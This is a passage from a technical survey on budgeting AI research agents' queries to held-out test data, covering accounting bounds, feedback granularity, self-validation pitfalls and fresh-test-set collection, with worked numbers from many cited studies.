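For research agents, the simplest rule is *equal shares*, such as 50 queries each. No agent can use up the whole budget, but one with a good idea may run out while another wastes its queries on a poor idea. If unused queries expire, agents also have a reason to use them on near-duplicates. *First come, first served* avoids idle quotas but rewards speed. An agent that submits quick, untested variants will take queries from one that trains each model for an hour. Luo and colleagues' scheduler let more jobs run in their tests than either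 first come, first served or an even split, but added a small delay.

Giving priority to promising work should produce more good models per query. *DPack* (2022) describes a scheduler that tries to fit in as many jobs as possible and can give more weight to valuable ones. On a workload from the Chinese company Alibaba, it ran 45% more jobs than Luo and colleagues' scheduler. Only 60% of the jobs it ran were requests for a fair share of the budget or less, compared with 90% under Luo and colleagues' scheduler. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) proposes a similar approach for agents that design experiments, in which each agent's quota of new measurements is set every round and can be zero.

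Giving promising agents priority gives every agent a reason to look promising. If the team judges promise by the agents' own forecasts, it encourages overconfidence. Using scores on the queried holdout instead favours lucky models and leaks information through the quotas, because an agent whose quota goes up learns that it is ahead. With four possible quotas, each announcement can reveal up to two bits per agent, which the budget has to include. The team can avoid these problems by using scores on a separate development set, which the agents may query freely, to decide which candidates deserve a query on the protected holdout.

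I would combine that rule with gradual release, so that some of the budget remains for later ideas. The incentives matter less when agents work for the team's final result, because they have less reason to compete for queries than agents judged on their own scores.

### Forks, merges and restarts

To charge answers to the right account, a team needs a record of what each submission could have depended on. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) lists events that change a team during a run. Agents start or retire, a run forks into branches, branches join, and results go into a store that later runs read. Akhbari proposes these terms for comparing systems, but the events also cover most of the points where answers pass from one agent to another.

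Forking is common because it improves results. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) splits a running agent into four copies at set intervals. Each copy keeps the files but starts with an empty chat history, and the copy with the best score carries on. On 13 tasks, this averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for a single uninterrupted run on the same budget. Earlier queries still count against the query budget after the chat is cleared, though, because the inherited program is the product of all the earlier answers.

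How much of the budget a fork uses depends on what happens to the losing branches. Suppose an agent has received 20 one-bit answers when it forks into four branches, and each branch then receives ten more. If the team keeps the best branch and deletes the others, later models depend on the original 20 bits, the winner's ten, and two bits for which branch won. With 5,000 examples, those 32 bits give an error bound of 5.1 points. If the team merges all four branches instead, later models depend on the original 20 bits and ten from each branch, and these 60 bits raise the bound to 6.7 points. The 5.1-point bound applies only if nothing from the losing branches is kept, including their notes.

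A restart opens a genuinely new account only if the new agent begins with no files, notes or checkpoints from earlier runs. Even then, someone who restarts an agent ten times and keeps the best result has to count that choice. People can carry answers across as well, for instance by rewriting the instructions after looking at the leaderboard. For each query, the log should therefore contain:

- the candidate, and the agent that submitted it
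- the exact answer, and everyone who could read it
- the notes, files and checkpoints that the agent had already read
- the branch or branches from which its program came
- any change that a person made to the instructions since the last query

If part of this is missing, it is safest to assume that every agent saw everything, because the bound for full sharing also covers any smaller amount of sharing.

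### Systems that come close

No system from 2025 or 2026 seems to give a team of research agents one shared budget for querying held-out data, although a limited search could easily have missed one. Several already have components that could support such a budget. Meta's AIRA2 keeps a shared population of solutions. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), parallel workers take research cycles from a single queue and share their conclusions with one another after each cycle. The queue rations computing effort, but the same program could also count the held-out scores given to workers.

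The nearest thing to pooled accounting is REUSE, the method that Sun and colleagues developed for systems that improve themselves. In each round, a language model proposes up to K changes, and a program tests all of them against the current system on the same held-out examples. The model learns only which change won, if any. After t − 1 rounds with p promotions, there are C(t − 1, p)·K^p possible histories. REUSE divides a total error probability α among them, so that each comparison in round t gets

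α / [ t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1) ].

These shares add up to no more than α however long the search lasts, so nobody has to fix the number of rounds or promotions in advance. In 30 runs of 200 rounds with 2,000 held-out examples, every change REUSE promoted also helped on separate data, and accuracy rose by 7.02 points. Promoting the best-scoring change each time raised accuracy by 7.04 points but promoted 75 changes that didn't help on separate data. Splitting α evenly among all possible comparisons gained only 2.35 points, probably because the test was too strict in the early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find.

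Sun and colleagues tested a single search process, but their proof allows the K candidates to come from different models. Nine agents could each submit one candidate per round and all learn which one won. In the nine-agent example, 50 rounds with seven improvements would give an error bound of 6.1 points, almost the same as the bound for one ladder with 450 separate queries. The agents would have to wait for each other at the end of every round. They could also compare their candidates on development data first and submit only the best one. K would then be 1, and confirming an improvement would take less evidence.

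## What coarse and noisy scores cost an agent's search

Rationing can slow an agent's search. If a change must raise the score by a set margin to be accepted, the agent discards real improvements that are too small to clear it. Added noise lets some harmful changes pass as improvements. An agent that gets only a yes-or-no answer can't tell how close a failed candidate came to passing. Any of these limits can also force the agent to make more queries to reach an equally good model. How much each limit slows the search depends mainly on how large the real improvements are compared with chance variation, and on what the agent can learn without the held-out data.

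### What yes-or-no answers can find

The counting argument that bounds overfitting to the holdout also bounds how much the agent can learn from it. T yes-or-no answers can produce at most 2^T transcripts, so if the training data and random seeds are fixed, the search can end at no more than 2^T different models.

A training program with ten settings and ten sensible values for each has 10 billion possible combinations, and identifying one of them takes at least 34 yes-or-no answers. The one-bit ladder with 50 queries and seven improvements allows about 16 million transcripts, so an agent that relied on those answers alone could reach only about one in 600 of the combinations. Real agents know beforehand that most combinations are poor and can rule out others on the training data, so the limit applies only to what they have to learn from the holdout.

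An agent can tune a single number efficiently using only comparisons. For example, a setting might run from 0 to 1, with accuracy rising to one peak and then falling, and the answers might contain no noise. Golden-section search then places each new trial so that comparing it with the best so far rules out 38% of the remaining range. Eleven trials narrow the range to less than 1% of the original. Exact scores can make the search faster if the curve is close to a parabola, because three points determine where a parabola peaks.

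Noise removes much of that advantage. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied searches that minimise a function f of d numeric settings. They assumed that f is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl and has a single lowest point. In one version of the problem, each query returns f(x) plus random noise with variance σ². In the other, the search learns only which of two points appears to be lower, and the answer is right with probability at least

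1/2 + min{ δ₀, μ·|f(x) − f(y)|^(κ−1) },

where δ₀ and μ are positive constants. The exponent κ controls how quickly the answers become unreliable as the two values get closer. With κ = 1, they stay equally reliable however close the values are. Comparing two scores with Gaussian noise corresponds to κ = 2.

For noisy scores, Jamieson and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee an average error below the order of √(dσ²/T) after T queries, where d is the number of settings and σ² is the noise variance. Their own method, which adjusts one setting at a time using only comparisons, achieves an error of order √(d³σ²/T) with Gaussian noise, ignoring logarithmic factors. The error therefore shrinks as 1/√T whether a method sees numerical scores or only comparisons. Given these bounds, comparisons could still need up to d² times as many queries to reach the same error, or 100 times as many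 for ten settings.

Noisy gradients would help an agent much more than precise scores, because a gradient shows how to change every setting at once. If each query returned one, the error could shrink as 1/T, where T is the number of queries. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 would then take about 100 queries instead of 10,000.

These theorems fit tuning better than research. They assume a search over a smooth, convex function, which doesn't describe rewriting a program. The one-bit ladder also compares a candidate only with the best so far, not with an arbitrary earlier model. The proofs assume new noise for every query, but a fixed holdout has the same sampling error every time, so repeated comparisons can't average it out.

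### Ten gains of 0.3 points

Suppose an agent has ten ideas, each of which raises accuracy by 0.3 points regardless of the others. It queries a Ladder with a margin of 1 point, which has released an accuracy of 80%. Suppose also, for now, that every score equals the true accuracy.

An agent that undoes every unconfirmed change reaches 80.3% with the first idea, but the Ladder returns the old score, so the agent undoes the change. The same happens with the other nine ideas, so the agent uses ten queries and keeps nothing. An agent that keeps unconfirmed changes reaches 81.2% with the fourth idea and gets a new score, which the Ladder rounds to 81%. It reaches 82.1% with the seventh idea and gets another new score. After the tenth idea, it has the full gain of 3 points, although the Ladder has not confirmed the last three ideas.

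Stacking works here because all four ideas raise the score. If one of them lowered it by 0.3 points, the agent would see only that the total gain had not reached the margin, and it couldn't tell which change to remove.

An exact score would not reliably reveal these gains either. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the variance of a measured difference between two models as (q − Δ²)/n, where q is the share of examples on which only one model is right, Δ is the true difference and n is the number of examples. For the earlier case of 5,000 examples and 5% disagreement, the standard error is about 0.32 points, slightly more than the 0.3-point gain. A true gain of that size would look positive about 83% of the time, and a change with no effect would look positive about half the time. The holdout would need about 22,000 examples for the gain to be twice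 its standard error.

Whether the agent should keep every apparent gain depends on how many of its ideas are bad. Suppose it also tries 90 ideas that cost 0.3 points each, undoes every change that fails to clear the required gain, and has independent luck each time. The expected results are:

| Gain required over the current score | Good ideas kept, of 10 | Bad ideas kept, of 90 | Total effect of the good ideas | Total effect of all 100 |
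|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 8.3 | 15.4 | +2.5 points | −2.1 points |
| 0.5 points | 2.6 | 0.5 | +0.8 points | +0.6 points |
| 1 point | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

Even a margin of half a point wastes most of the agent's ideas if all of them are good, but it turns a loss into a gain if nine in ten are bad. The margin causes all of the harm to the search here. Replacing exact scores with yes-or-no answers would change nothing in the table, because the agent only needs to know whether a candidate met the requirement.

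Added noise does more damage than coarse scores. If every released score carries Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the noise in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A good idea then looks better than the current program 58% of the time, and a bad one 42%. The agent would have to average 20 scores for each model to reduce the added noise to the level of the sampling error, and every resubmission would count against the budget.

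### Acceptance rules and lock-in

Real proposals can be closer to the pessimistic case. Hu and Tang had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' requests and solving mathematics problems. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and a program scored them on the same small selection set. Hu and Tang measured the real effect on a separate set of 600 questions. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task.

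In theory, this calls for a stricter rule. Suppose the proposals' true effects have mean μ and standard deviation s, and the measurement error has standard deviation e. If both are normally distributed and the errors are independent, the best threshold for a single decision on new data is −μ·e²/s². For example, if the average proposal lowers the score by 1 point, s is 1 point and e is 1.5 points, an agent should accept a proposal only if its apparent gain is at least 2.25 points.

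Hu and Tang tested two stricter rules for accepting a rewrite in a preregistered experiment, with four combinations of model and task and eight runs of each. The baseline was greedy acceptance, which keeps the best-scoring rewrite if it beats the current instruction at all. With 16 selection examples, a threshold calibrated on pilot runs ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average. Choosing a rewrite on half the examples and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below. Both differences could be due to chance.

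A significance test at the 5% level did much worse, lowering scores on the question-sorting task by 7.4 and 12.3 points for the two models tested. With 16 examples, a rewrite must correct at least five answers to pass such a test, which is an apparent gain of 31 points if it makes no correct answers wrong.

Greedy acceptance may do well because reusing the selection set automatically makes it stricter, a possible effect that Hu and Tang call "lock-in". Suppose the current instruction is right 70% of the time but scores 84% on the selection set by luck. A rewrite that is right 75% of the time and scores 75% will be rejected, even though it is better. To be accepted, a rewrite whose score matches its true accuracy would have to be more than 14 points better than the current instruction.

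Margins of this size are realistic for tiny selection sets. After 11 to 20 rounds, with the error in the starting instruction's score subtracted, the current instruction's score was 13.6 points too high with 16 examples, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. Lock-in blocks harmful changes as well as good ones, and the experiment could not show how many real improvements it blocked. Lock-in should be weaker when candidates' scores share the current program's chance error, as often happens with small edits of the same code.

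These results agree with Sun and colleagues' test of REUSE, where strict testing eliminated false promotions but final accuracy was almost the same as with greedy promotion. A strict rule can make the recorded improvements more trustworthy without producing a better model.

More selection data sometimes improved the models. Going from 16 to 256 examples raised the smaller model's real gain on question sorting from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but made no clear difference in mathematics. More candidates can also make up for noisier scores. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, a program that improves prompts by having a language model study failed attempts, with a budget of 2,250 evaluations. It built a pool of 91 programs with 16 validation examples and 9 programs with 256. The real gains on question sorting were similar, at 18.5 points with 16 examples and 19.0 with 256.

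Another approach is to reject a change only if it looks clearly worse. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) used such a rule in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, where a language model rewrote the software around a small travel-planning model. A program rejected a rewrite if the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.02 or if certain other measures got noticeably worse. It kept the better of the acceptable rewrites and measured the result again in four new runs. 18 of the 26 rewrites were acceptable, and the score on 72 unseen tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.30.

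This rule would keep all ten gains of 0.3 points but also accept many small losses. The new runs removed luck in the model's behaviour but not in the choice of tasks. Tian and colleagues did not compare the rule with a stricter one, so it is unclear how much the tolerance helped.

### Small gains on 100 questions

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, measured the noise in two programs that make such decisions, GEPA and SkillOpt. SkillOpt edits a file of advice for a language model and accepts an edit only if the edited file beats the best score so far on a selection set.

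In one case, GEPA compared nine prompts on 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several passages. The standard error of one comparison was 1.8 points. Using the same formula as Zhang and Zhao, the researchers estimated that the best of nine equally good prompts would appear about 3.8 points better than the starting prompt. The formula overestimates the false gain for so few candidates, and a simulation put the typical figure at 2.6 points. GEPA's winner appeared 1.3 points better than the starting prompt but scored 0.8 points lower than it on the test questions.

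SkillOpt made a worse mistake on the same kind of question. After 20 evaluations, it had accepted a single edit, which appeared to gain 0.8 points but lowered the test score by 6.2 points. One-bit feedback would have hidden how small the apparent gain was.

However, the size of a gain doesn't reliably predict whether test performance will improve. On mathematics problems, GEPA's apparent gain of 6 points was larger than 95% of simulated false gains, and test performance improved. But with a different language model, a SkillOpt edit on HotpotQA raised the selection score by 15.6 points and lowered the test score by 3.2. Giummarra and colleagues therefore don't recommend using their estimate as an acceptance threshold.

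### How much of a score search methods use

An agent can use a score to choose which program to build on and to get ideas for what to try next. Many search methods need very little detail in the score to choose a program.

*FML-bench* compared six research agents on its 18 tasks, using the same language model and 100 steps per run for each. A greedy hill-climber, which uses the usual keep-or-undo loop, improved its score by an average of 0.192, where 1 is the full range of the measure. The best agent, which used a much more elaborate tree search, averaged 0.193, and the other four averaged between 0.132 and 0.178.

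All the agents saw exact scores, though, and may have used them to come up with ideas, so the comparison doesn't show that one-bit feedback would have worked as well.

The hill-climber did best where small edits often helped. On tasks where improvements were rare, it came sixth out of seven agents, including one the researchers built themselves. Their agent starts as a hill-climber and branches out from several good programs when progress stalls. It had the highest average improvement, 0.208, although its lead was small given only three runs per task. With one-bit feedback, an agent can still detect a stall and identify every program that once held the record, but not the rejected programs that came close.

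The rule for choosing what to build on also made little difference in Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. They ran coding agents on Kaggle tasks for 24 hours under four rules. An agent (1) built on the latest attempt, (2) built on the one with the best validation score, (3) built on one chosen by balancing its rank against how often the search had already used it, or (4) started afresh each time. No rule was significantly better than another, and the largest difference was 2.7 percentile points, even though the first and fourth rules ignored scores when choosing a starting point. Except when starting afresh, however, the agents could read notes on earlier solutions, which gave them plenty of other guidance.

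*RoboPhD* describes a search that ranks programs through head-to-head contests. In each round, three programs attempt the same 20 randomly chosen training examples. Each program has an Elo rating that rises when the program wins and falls when it loses. Beating a higher-rated program raises the rating more, but the margin of victory has no effect.

A single round is weak evidence of which program is best. If the programs' true accuracies are 70%, 69% and 68%, the best one comes first in only 45% of rounds, and a random choice would pick it 33% of the time. Yet with 1,500 evaluations per search, this method beat GEPA and greedy hill-climbing on three of four benchmarks. On a set of abstract puzzles, it raised accuracy from 27.8% to 65.8%, while GEPA reached 58.5% and the hill-climber 54.2%. A simpler version, which compares one challenger with the current champion in each round, reached 67.0%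 on the puzzles but did slightly worse overall.

Both versions gave the language model that wrote new programs a detailed report on every example, showing where each program had failed. Crude rankings were enough to select programs when the model also had this feedback.

Leaving out useful detail can steer a search towards the wrong problems. In the travel-planning experiment by Tian and colleagues, the evidence given to the rewriting model began with figures on the software's own checks and never summarised which requirements the finished plans had failed. The rewrites reduced the share of runs that got stuck in loops or ran out of steps from 64% to 37%. But the share that produced a poor plan rose from 10% to 28%, partly because runs that used to get stuck now finished. The model could not have learned what was wrong with the plans from a more precise overall score.

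### Scoring on training data

An agent can replace much of the missing information by setting aside part of its labelled training data and scoring candidates on it. It can run these tests as often as it likes and look at every mistake, because the data are not part of the protected holdout. It then needs to query the holdout only to confirm the most promising candidates.

Several recent systems work this way. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), agents working on protein data selected their own validation examples from the training set and used them throughout the search. In *A-Train* (2026), agents look for cheaper ways to train models. They can freely use development data but can't see the official feedback data. The official evaluator compares a candidate's loss with a reference's on each example, and requires the 95% upper limit on the candidate's extra loss to stay within a set tolerance.

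*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) goes further by showing the agent only the results of its training episodes. Scores on a separate validation set determine when the run stops and which version to keep, but the agent never sees them, so they can't guide what it tries next.

Self-scoring can work well on ordinary prediction tasks. Brilliantov and colleagues never showed their agents a test score, so the agents had to choose entries using their own validation scores. In a single 24-hour session, the chosen entry was on average 1.9 percentile points below the entry with the best test score. With many independent attempts, the gap was 6.8 points. The researchers suggest that an agent in one long session keeps using the same validation procedure, which makes its scores easier to compare. As with the earlier Kaggle agents, luck accounts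 for part of the gap.

Self-scoring fails if the agent's own validation examples are too similar to its training examples. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026), agents predicted how financial contracts would rank by their returns over the following 20 trading days. The return periods for two consecutive days share 19 of their 20 days. If an agent chooses its validation days at random, most of them have near-copies in the training data, and a model can score well by memorising those near-copies.

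In 26 of the 28 runs that held out random days, the agent claimed a correlation with the real outcomes more than 0.2 higher than it later achieved. The achieved correlations were typically only slightly above 0.1. In another 115 runs, the agent trained on earlier days and validated on later ones, and its claims were about right. Some agents noticed the problem and changed their split. When the prompt required blocks of days with a gap between them, no claim was too high by more than 0.05.

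A properly separated period can mislead an agent too. In the same experiments, 96% of the valid runs had a negative correlation on a practice period, but 98% had a positive one in all four later test periods. An agent that trusted the practice scores would have discarded nearly all its good models. More precise scores would only have made it more confident in that mistake, because the practice period, despite its many rows, covered a single stretch of market history.

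Self-scoring also uses up examples that could have trained the model. If the protected holdout comes from the same supply of labels, even fewer are left for training. Meta's AIRA2 set aside 20% of its labelled data for hidden scoring and selection, while the agents it was compared with could use all of theirs.

### When coarse feedback is cheap

Coarse feedback does little harm to an agent's search when a typical improvement is several times larger than the chance variation in a comparison. On 5,000 examples with 10% disagreement, the standard error is about 0.45 points, so a yes-or-no answer about a gain of 3 points is almost certain to be right, and an exact score would rarely change the agent's decision. Coarse feedback also does less harm if many of the agent's ideas work and if the agent can study its mistakes on labelled examples of the same kind. The agents in Bertran and colleagues'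 one-bit experiment had large holdouts, labelled training data and large gains to find, so their success is unsurprising.

Coarse and noisy scores hinder an agent more late in a search, when most remaining gains are a few tenths of a point. A fixed margin is then the most harmful limit, especially if the agent undoes every unconfirmed change. The agent can reduce the harm by testing each idea on development data, combining those that seem to help, and using one query to test the combination. This doesn't work if the agent has no development data or if those data differ from the holdout.

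Near misses matter more when improvements are rare or each training run takes days, because the agent has little chance of rediscovering a promising idea it rejected. Added noise means extra queries whenever the agent has to average several answers.

Small holdouts are the hardest case because exact scores help most there but are also easiest to overfit. A team that needs to detect half-point gains reliably has to collect more than 100 examples, whether its scores are exact, coarse or noisy.

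## Collecting fresh test data instead of rationing the old

Rationing makes a fixed supply of held-out examples last longer. If a team can also collect new examples, the choice between rationing and collecting depends partly on how many new examples it would need.

### Labels for 50 queries

Suppose a research agent will make 50 queries, and its team wants 95% confidence that the scores it relies on are within one point of the true scores. Solving the counting argument's error bound for the number of examples gives

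n = ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²),

where N is the number of models that the bound has to cover. A margin of one point means ε = 0.01, so the denominator is 0.0002.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Labels | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finished model, scored once | ln(40) / 0.0002 | 18,400 | Nothing during the search |
| 50 models fixed in advance | ln(2,000) / 0.0002 | 38,000 | Nothing until the end |
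| One-bit ladder, at most seven improvements | ln(3.9 billion) / 0.0002 | 110,000 | Whether each model improved |
| New set after each improvement, at most seven | 6 × ln(12,000) / 0.0002 | 280,000 | The same, plus exact scores when a set retires |
| New set for every query | 50 × ln(2,000) / 0.0002 | 1.9 million | An exact score for every model |

The third row uses Bertran and colleagues' bound, with 13,983,816 possible transcripts and δ = 0.05/7. In the last row, every model is independent of the examples used to score it, so N returns to 50, but the team has to buy 38,000 labels 50 times.

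The fourth row uses Renggli and colleagues' scheme of retiring a set once a model passes on it, so the submissions to each set can follow only one path. The first model automatically counts as an improvement, which leaves six sets to collect. The team must also score the previous best model again on each new set.

Using a new test set for every query needs about 1.8 million more labels than the one-bit ladder. The extra labels provide an exact score for every model, including the failures, and remove the limit on improvements. At two seconds per label, the rate that Renggli and colleagues assumed, labelling takes about 61 hours for the ladder and about 1,060 hours for the separate sets. The extra labels could easily be wasted, because the agents in the one-bit experiment found equally good models without exact scores.

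If a team insists on exact scores, it should discard each test set after one use. Under the counting argument, 50 exact scores from a single reused set would need about 3.7 million labels, nearly twice as many as 50 separate sets would.

Longer searches favour the ladder even more. For 1,000 queries, the ladder needs about 200,000 labels if it still stops after seven improvements, while separate sets need 53 million. All these figures are for the worst case.

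### A database that charges for answers

Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *The Everlasting Database*, designed a scoring service that charges for queries and uses the money to buy more data. It can answer queries indefinitely, and with high probability every answer is within a tolerance τ of the true score. It works as follows:

1. The service buys two sets of examples of equal size, S and T.
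2. It scores each submitted model on both sets. If the scores differ by no more than τ/2, it returns the score on S with a little added noise. For the i-th query it has ever answered, it charges 96/(τ²·i), where the unit is the cost of one example.
3. If the scores differ by more, the queries have probably overfitted S. The user who sent the latest query pays whatever the service still lacks to buy two new sets, each three times as large as the old ones.
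4. The service answers that query from the new sets and can release the old ones as free training data.

The service also replaces its data after a fixed number of queries, but by then the ordinary charges have covered the cost.

For a user whose M queries don't depend on any earlier answers, the total price is, with high probability, at most

(96/τ²) · (1 + ln M).

If M queries may depend on one another, but not on answers given to anyone else, the total data required is of order √M·ln²(M/β)/τ², where β is the tolerated failure probability. Ignoring the logarithms, 100 times as many adaptive queries require ten times as much data.

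The constants are far too large for most teams. At a tolerance of one point, 50 queries chosen without using earlier answers could require up to 4.7 million labels, although 38,000 would be enough to answer them directly. The service also needs about 1.8 million labels before it opens, for β = 0.05. The number of labels required per query does fall quickly with use, from 960,000 for the first to about one for the millionth. For 50 adaptive queries, however, the proof rules out an early replacement that uses many labels only if each set has about 1.4 billion examples. Woodworth and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are large and expect a tighter analysis to reduce them.

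Some features of the scheme would suit research agents. The service doesn't need to know who sent a query, so agents can't get around the rules by opening extra accounts. The guarantee also holds even if users learn something from the prices. Since the service charges heavily for queries that expose overfitting, an agent has a reason to search on free data and submit only its best candidates. Woodworth and colleagues intend the service for this kind of final check.

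But the price of a single adaptive query can be enormous, and it grows as the sets grow, so an agent with a fixed budget can't plan for it. A variant built on Thresholdout limits the price of each query but charges more to users who ignore earlier answers. The price guarantee for adaptive users also fails if an agent reads other teams' results, although the answers stay accurate. A price changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent has something else to spend the money on. A team could arrange this by deducting from the agent's computing time, a little for each query and a lot for forcing a replacement. The proof wouldn't cover these improvised deductions, but they would at least discourage careless queries.

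### When new data differ from the old

The Everlasting Database assumes that new examples come from the same population as the old ones, which is hard to arrange when people select and label the data. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues re-created the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after researchers had used the originals for almost ten years. They took 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

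A drop like this has three possible parts:

- the overfitting gap on the old set
- a difference between the old and new populations
- chance in the choice of new images

With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point of the drop at most. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared many models. Later models' advantage over earlier ones grew on the new images. Each extra point on the old set went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If overfitting had caused the drop, that advantage should have shrunk, because later models owed more to years of tuning on the old images. The rankings also barely changed. This doesn't rule out overfitting that lowered every model's score by the same amount, and Recht and colleagues say that detecting it would take a new sample from exactly the same population.

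The new ImageNet images were harder because of how the researchers had chosen them. At least ten online workers had judged whether each image showed its supposed class. The researchers built three test sets that differed in how often workers had to agree, and average accuracy varied by about 14 points between them, although every set contained correctly labelled images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the original drop to statistical bias in matching new images to old ones by agreement rate. A rate based on so few workers is noisy, so a new image can have the same measured rate as an old one and still be harder. After they remeasured the rates and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

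Such a shift could badly mislead a research agent. If a team replaces the holdout its agent has been querying with new images that are 11 points harder, but keeps the old record as the score to beat, candidates can fail even when they are better than the current best model. The team has to score the current best model on the new set before the search continues, and compare models only on the same examples.

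The surest way to get matching test data is to collect it at the start. If ImageNet's creators had randomly split a larger collection and kept one part hidden for several years, researchers could have measured the overfitting gap directly. Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve for ImageNet or CIFAR-10.

### Forecasts for years outside the search

Fresh data sometimes becomes available as time passes. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Minchul Shin of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia had a coding agent look for better ways to combine 23 forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. Three independent searches ran 661 experiments in total, each scored on the 65 quarters from late 2000 to the end of 2016. Shin assembled a holdout of the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, so the agents couldn't have found it in their files.

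The table gives each rule's typical error as a fraction of the error from simply averaging the forecasts, so lower is better:

| Rule | Search period | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Second search | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Third search | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |
| Best earlier rule in the search period | 0.916 | 0.974 | 1.020 |

Two of the three discovered rules still beat the standard benchmarks, though the second rule's advantage shrank from 49% to 19%. The third had looked better than the first during the search but then did worse than a simple average.

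Some of that shrinkage may reflect changed conditions instead of overfitting. The simple average's error roughly doubled between the two periods, mostly because of the pandemic year, and without 2020 it was lower than in the earlier period. The evidence for the two successful rules is also weak because, with only 36 quarters, neither beat the simple average by a statistically significant amount. The language model may also have known about events after 2016 from its training, which is one reason the study treats the holdout as "a guardrail rather than proof".

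If someone now revises the third rule in response to its failure, the same 36 quarters can't be used to test the new version independently. Another 36 quarters of data won't be available until the end of 2034.

### When a final test becomes search data

Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026) state in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* that if held-out results guide a later revision, they become part of the search feedback, and the revision needs a fresh held-out evaluation. In their system, agents design training data, rewards and lesson plans for language models. The software stores held-out scores separately, so that they can't affect which models it keeps, how it ranks ideas or what the agents remember.

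One of their experiments shows how easily a team could break the rule. Agents chose mathematics training examples, guided by a model's results on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American contest with 30 problems. The score was the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. Late in the search, the average score over three runs rose from 47.8% to 54.4% on the 2024 edition but fell from 46.7% to 41.1% on the 2025 edition, which the agents never saw.

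Ding and colleagues consider this consistent with overfitting. The fall is five problems out of 90 across the three runs, so it could also be chance. Either way, anyone who saw these results would be tempted to use the models from the peak. The 2025 problems would then have helped to choose those models, and an unbiased score would require another edition of the contest.

If a team starts a new search because a candidate failed on held-out data, the new search depends on that result. *SoL-Pi* (2026) describes agents that looked for ways to make the software around a language model more efficient. The researchers reserved one benchmark for the end, and a candidate that failed it was rejected without further optimisation.

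A few such answers add little to the labels required if they are coarse. Suppose the team learns only that each candidate failed, until one passes and the reserve is retired. Every answer before a pass is then the same, so ten successive searches can submit only ten possible models. The bound requires ln(400)/0.0002, or about 30,000 labels, instead of 18,400 for one model. Ding and colleagues' rule is therefore stricter than necessary for a planned series of pass-or-fail checks. But if the team looks at exact scores or the mistakes behind them, it needs a new set.

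### Benchmarks on a schedule

Some benchmarks now replace their questions regularly, mainly because new language models may have seen the old ones in training. MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, publishes a new edition of ArXivMath every month and retires each edition after three months. The questions come from recent research papers. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, report that one edition costs about $100 in model calls and takes a day of human review. They still had to skip the July 2026 edition because they lacked the funds to create and evaluate it. A companion set that asks for formal proofs comes out only quarterly, because translating the problems into formal language is expensive.

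In August 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues also made the questions harder, because models had improved. Scores from before and after that change aren't comparable, and even the editions since then differ. Between September and October, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 64.2% to 45.7%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell only from 87.7% to 83.0%. As with the re-created image sets, the ranking changed less than the scores. Across the August, September and October editions, the order of the five models in their main comparison changed just once, when Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 swapped second and third place.

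Other benchmarks change more gradually. LiveBench, which covers several subjects, replaces about a sixth of its questions every month, so a full turnover takes about six months, according to *Position* (2026). An agent that could query it every month would see mostly the same questions as the month before. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a test of programming in obscure languages, combines renewal with rationing. Its plan is to add at least 40 new private problems every six months, starting in November 2026, and to publish only overall results, never which private problems a model solved.

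These sets are too small to measure gains of a point or two. The August edition of ArXivMath had 57 questions, so a single model's score has a worst-case margin of error of 18 points. Replacing questions keeps a benchmark from going stale, but measuring small gains precisely requires far more questions.

### Cheap, slow and impossible renewal

The price of new examples varies widely. In *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026), agents built executable software tasks from a written description for an average of $0.79 and 36 minutes each. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports $19.66 per coding environment, nearly all of it for graphics processors. Of the 198 *BenchMeUp* tasks, 180 met all the researchers' criteria. Defects in the other 9% could shift a score by several points, and buying more tasks of the same quality would not remove that error, so someone still has to check them.

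The next table shows what these rates imply for 18,400 new examples, enough to measure one finished model to within a point:

| Kind of example | Price or pace | 18,400 new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Simple labels | 2 seconds each | About 10 hours of work |
| Software tasks | $0.79 each | About $15,000 |
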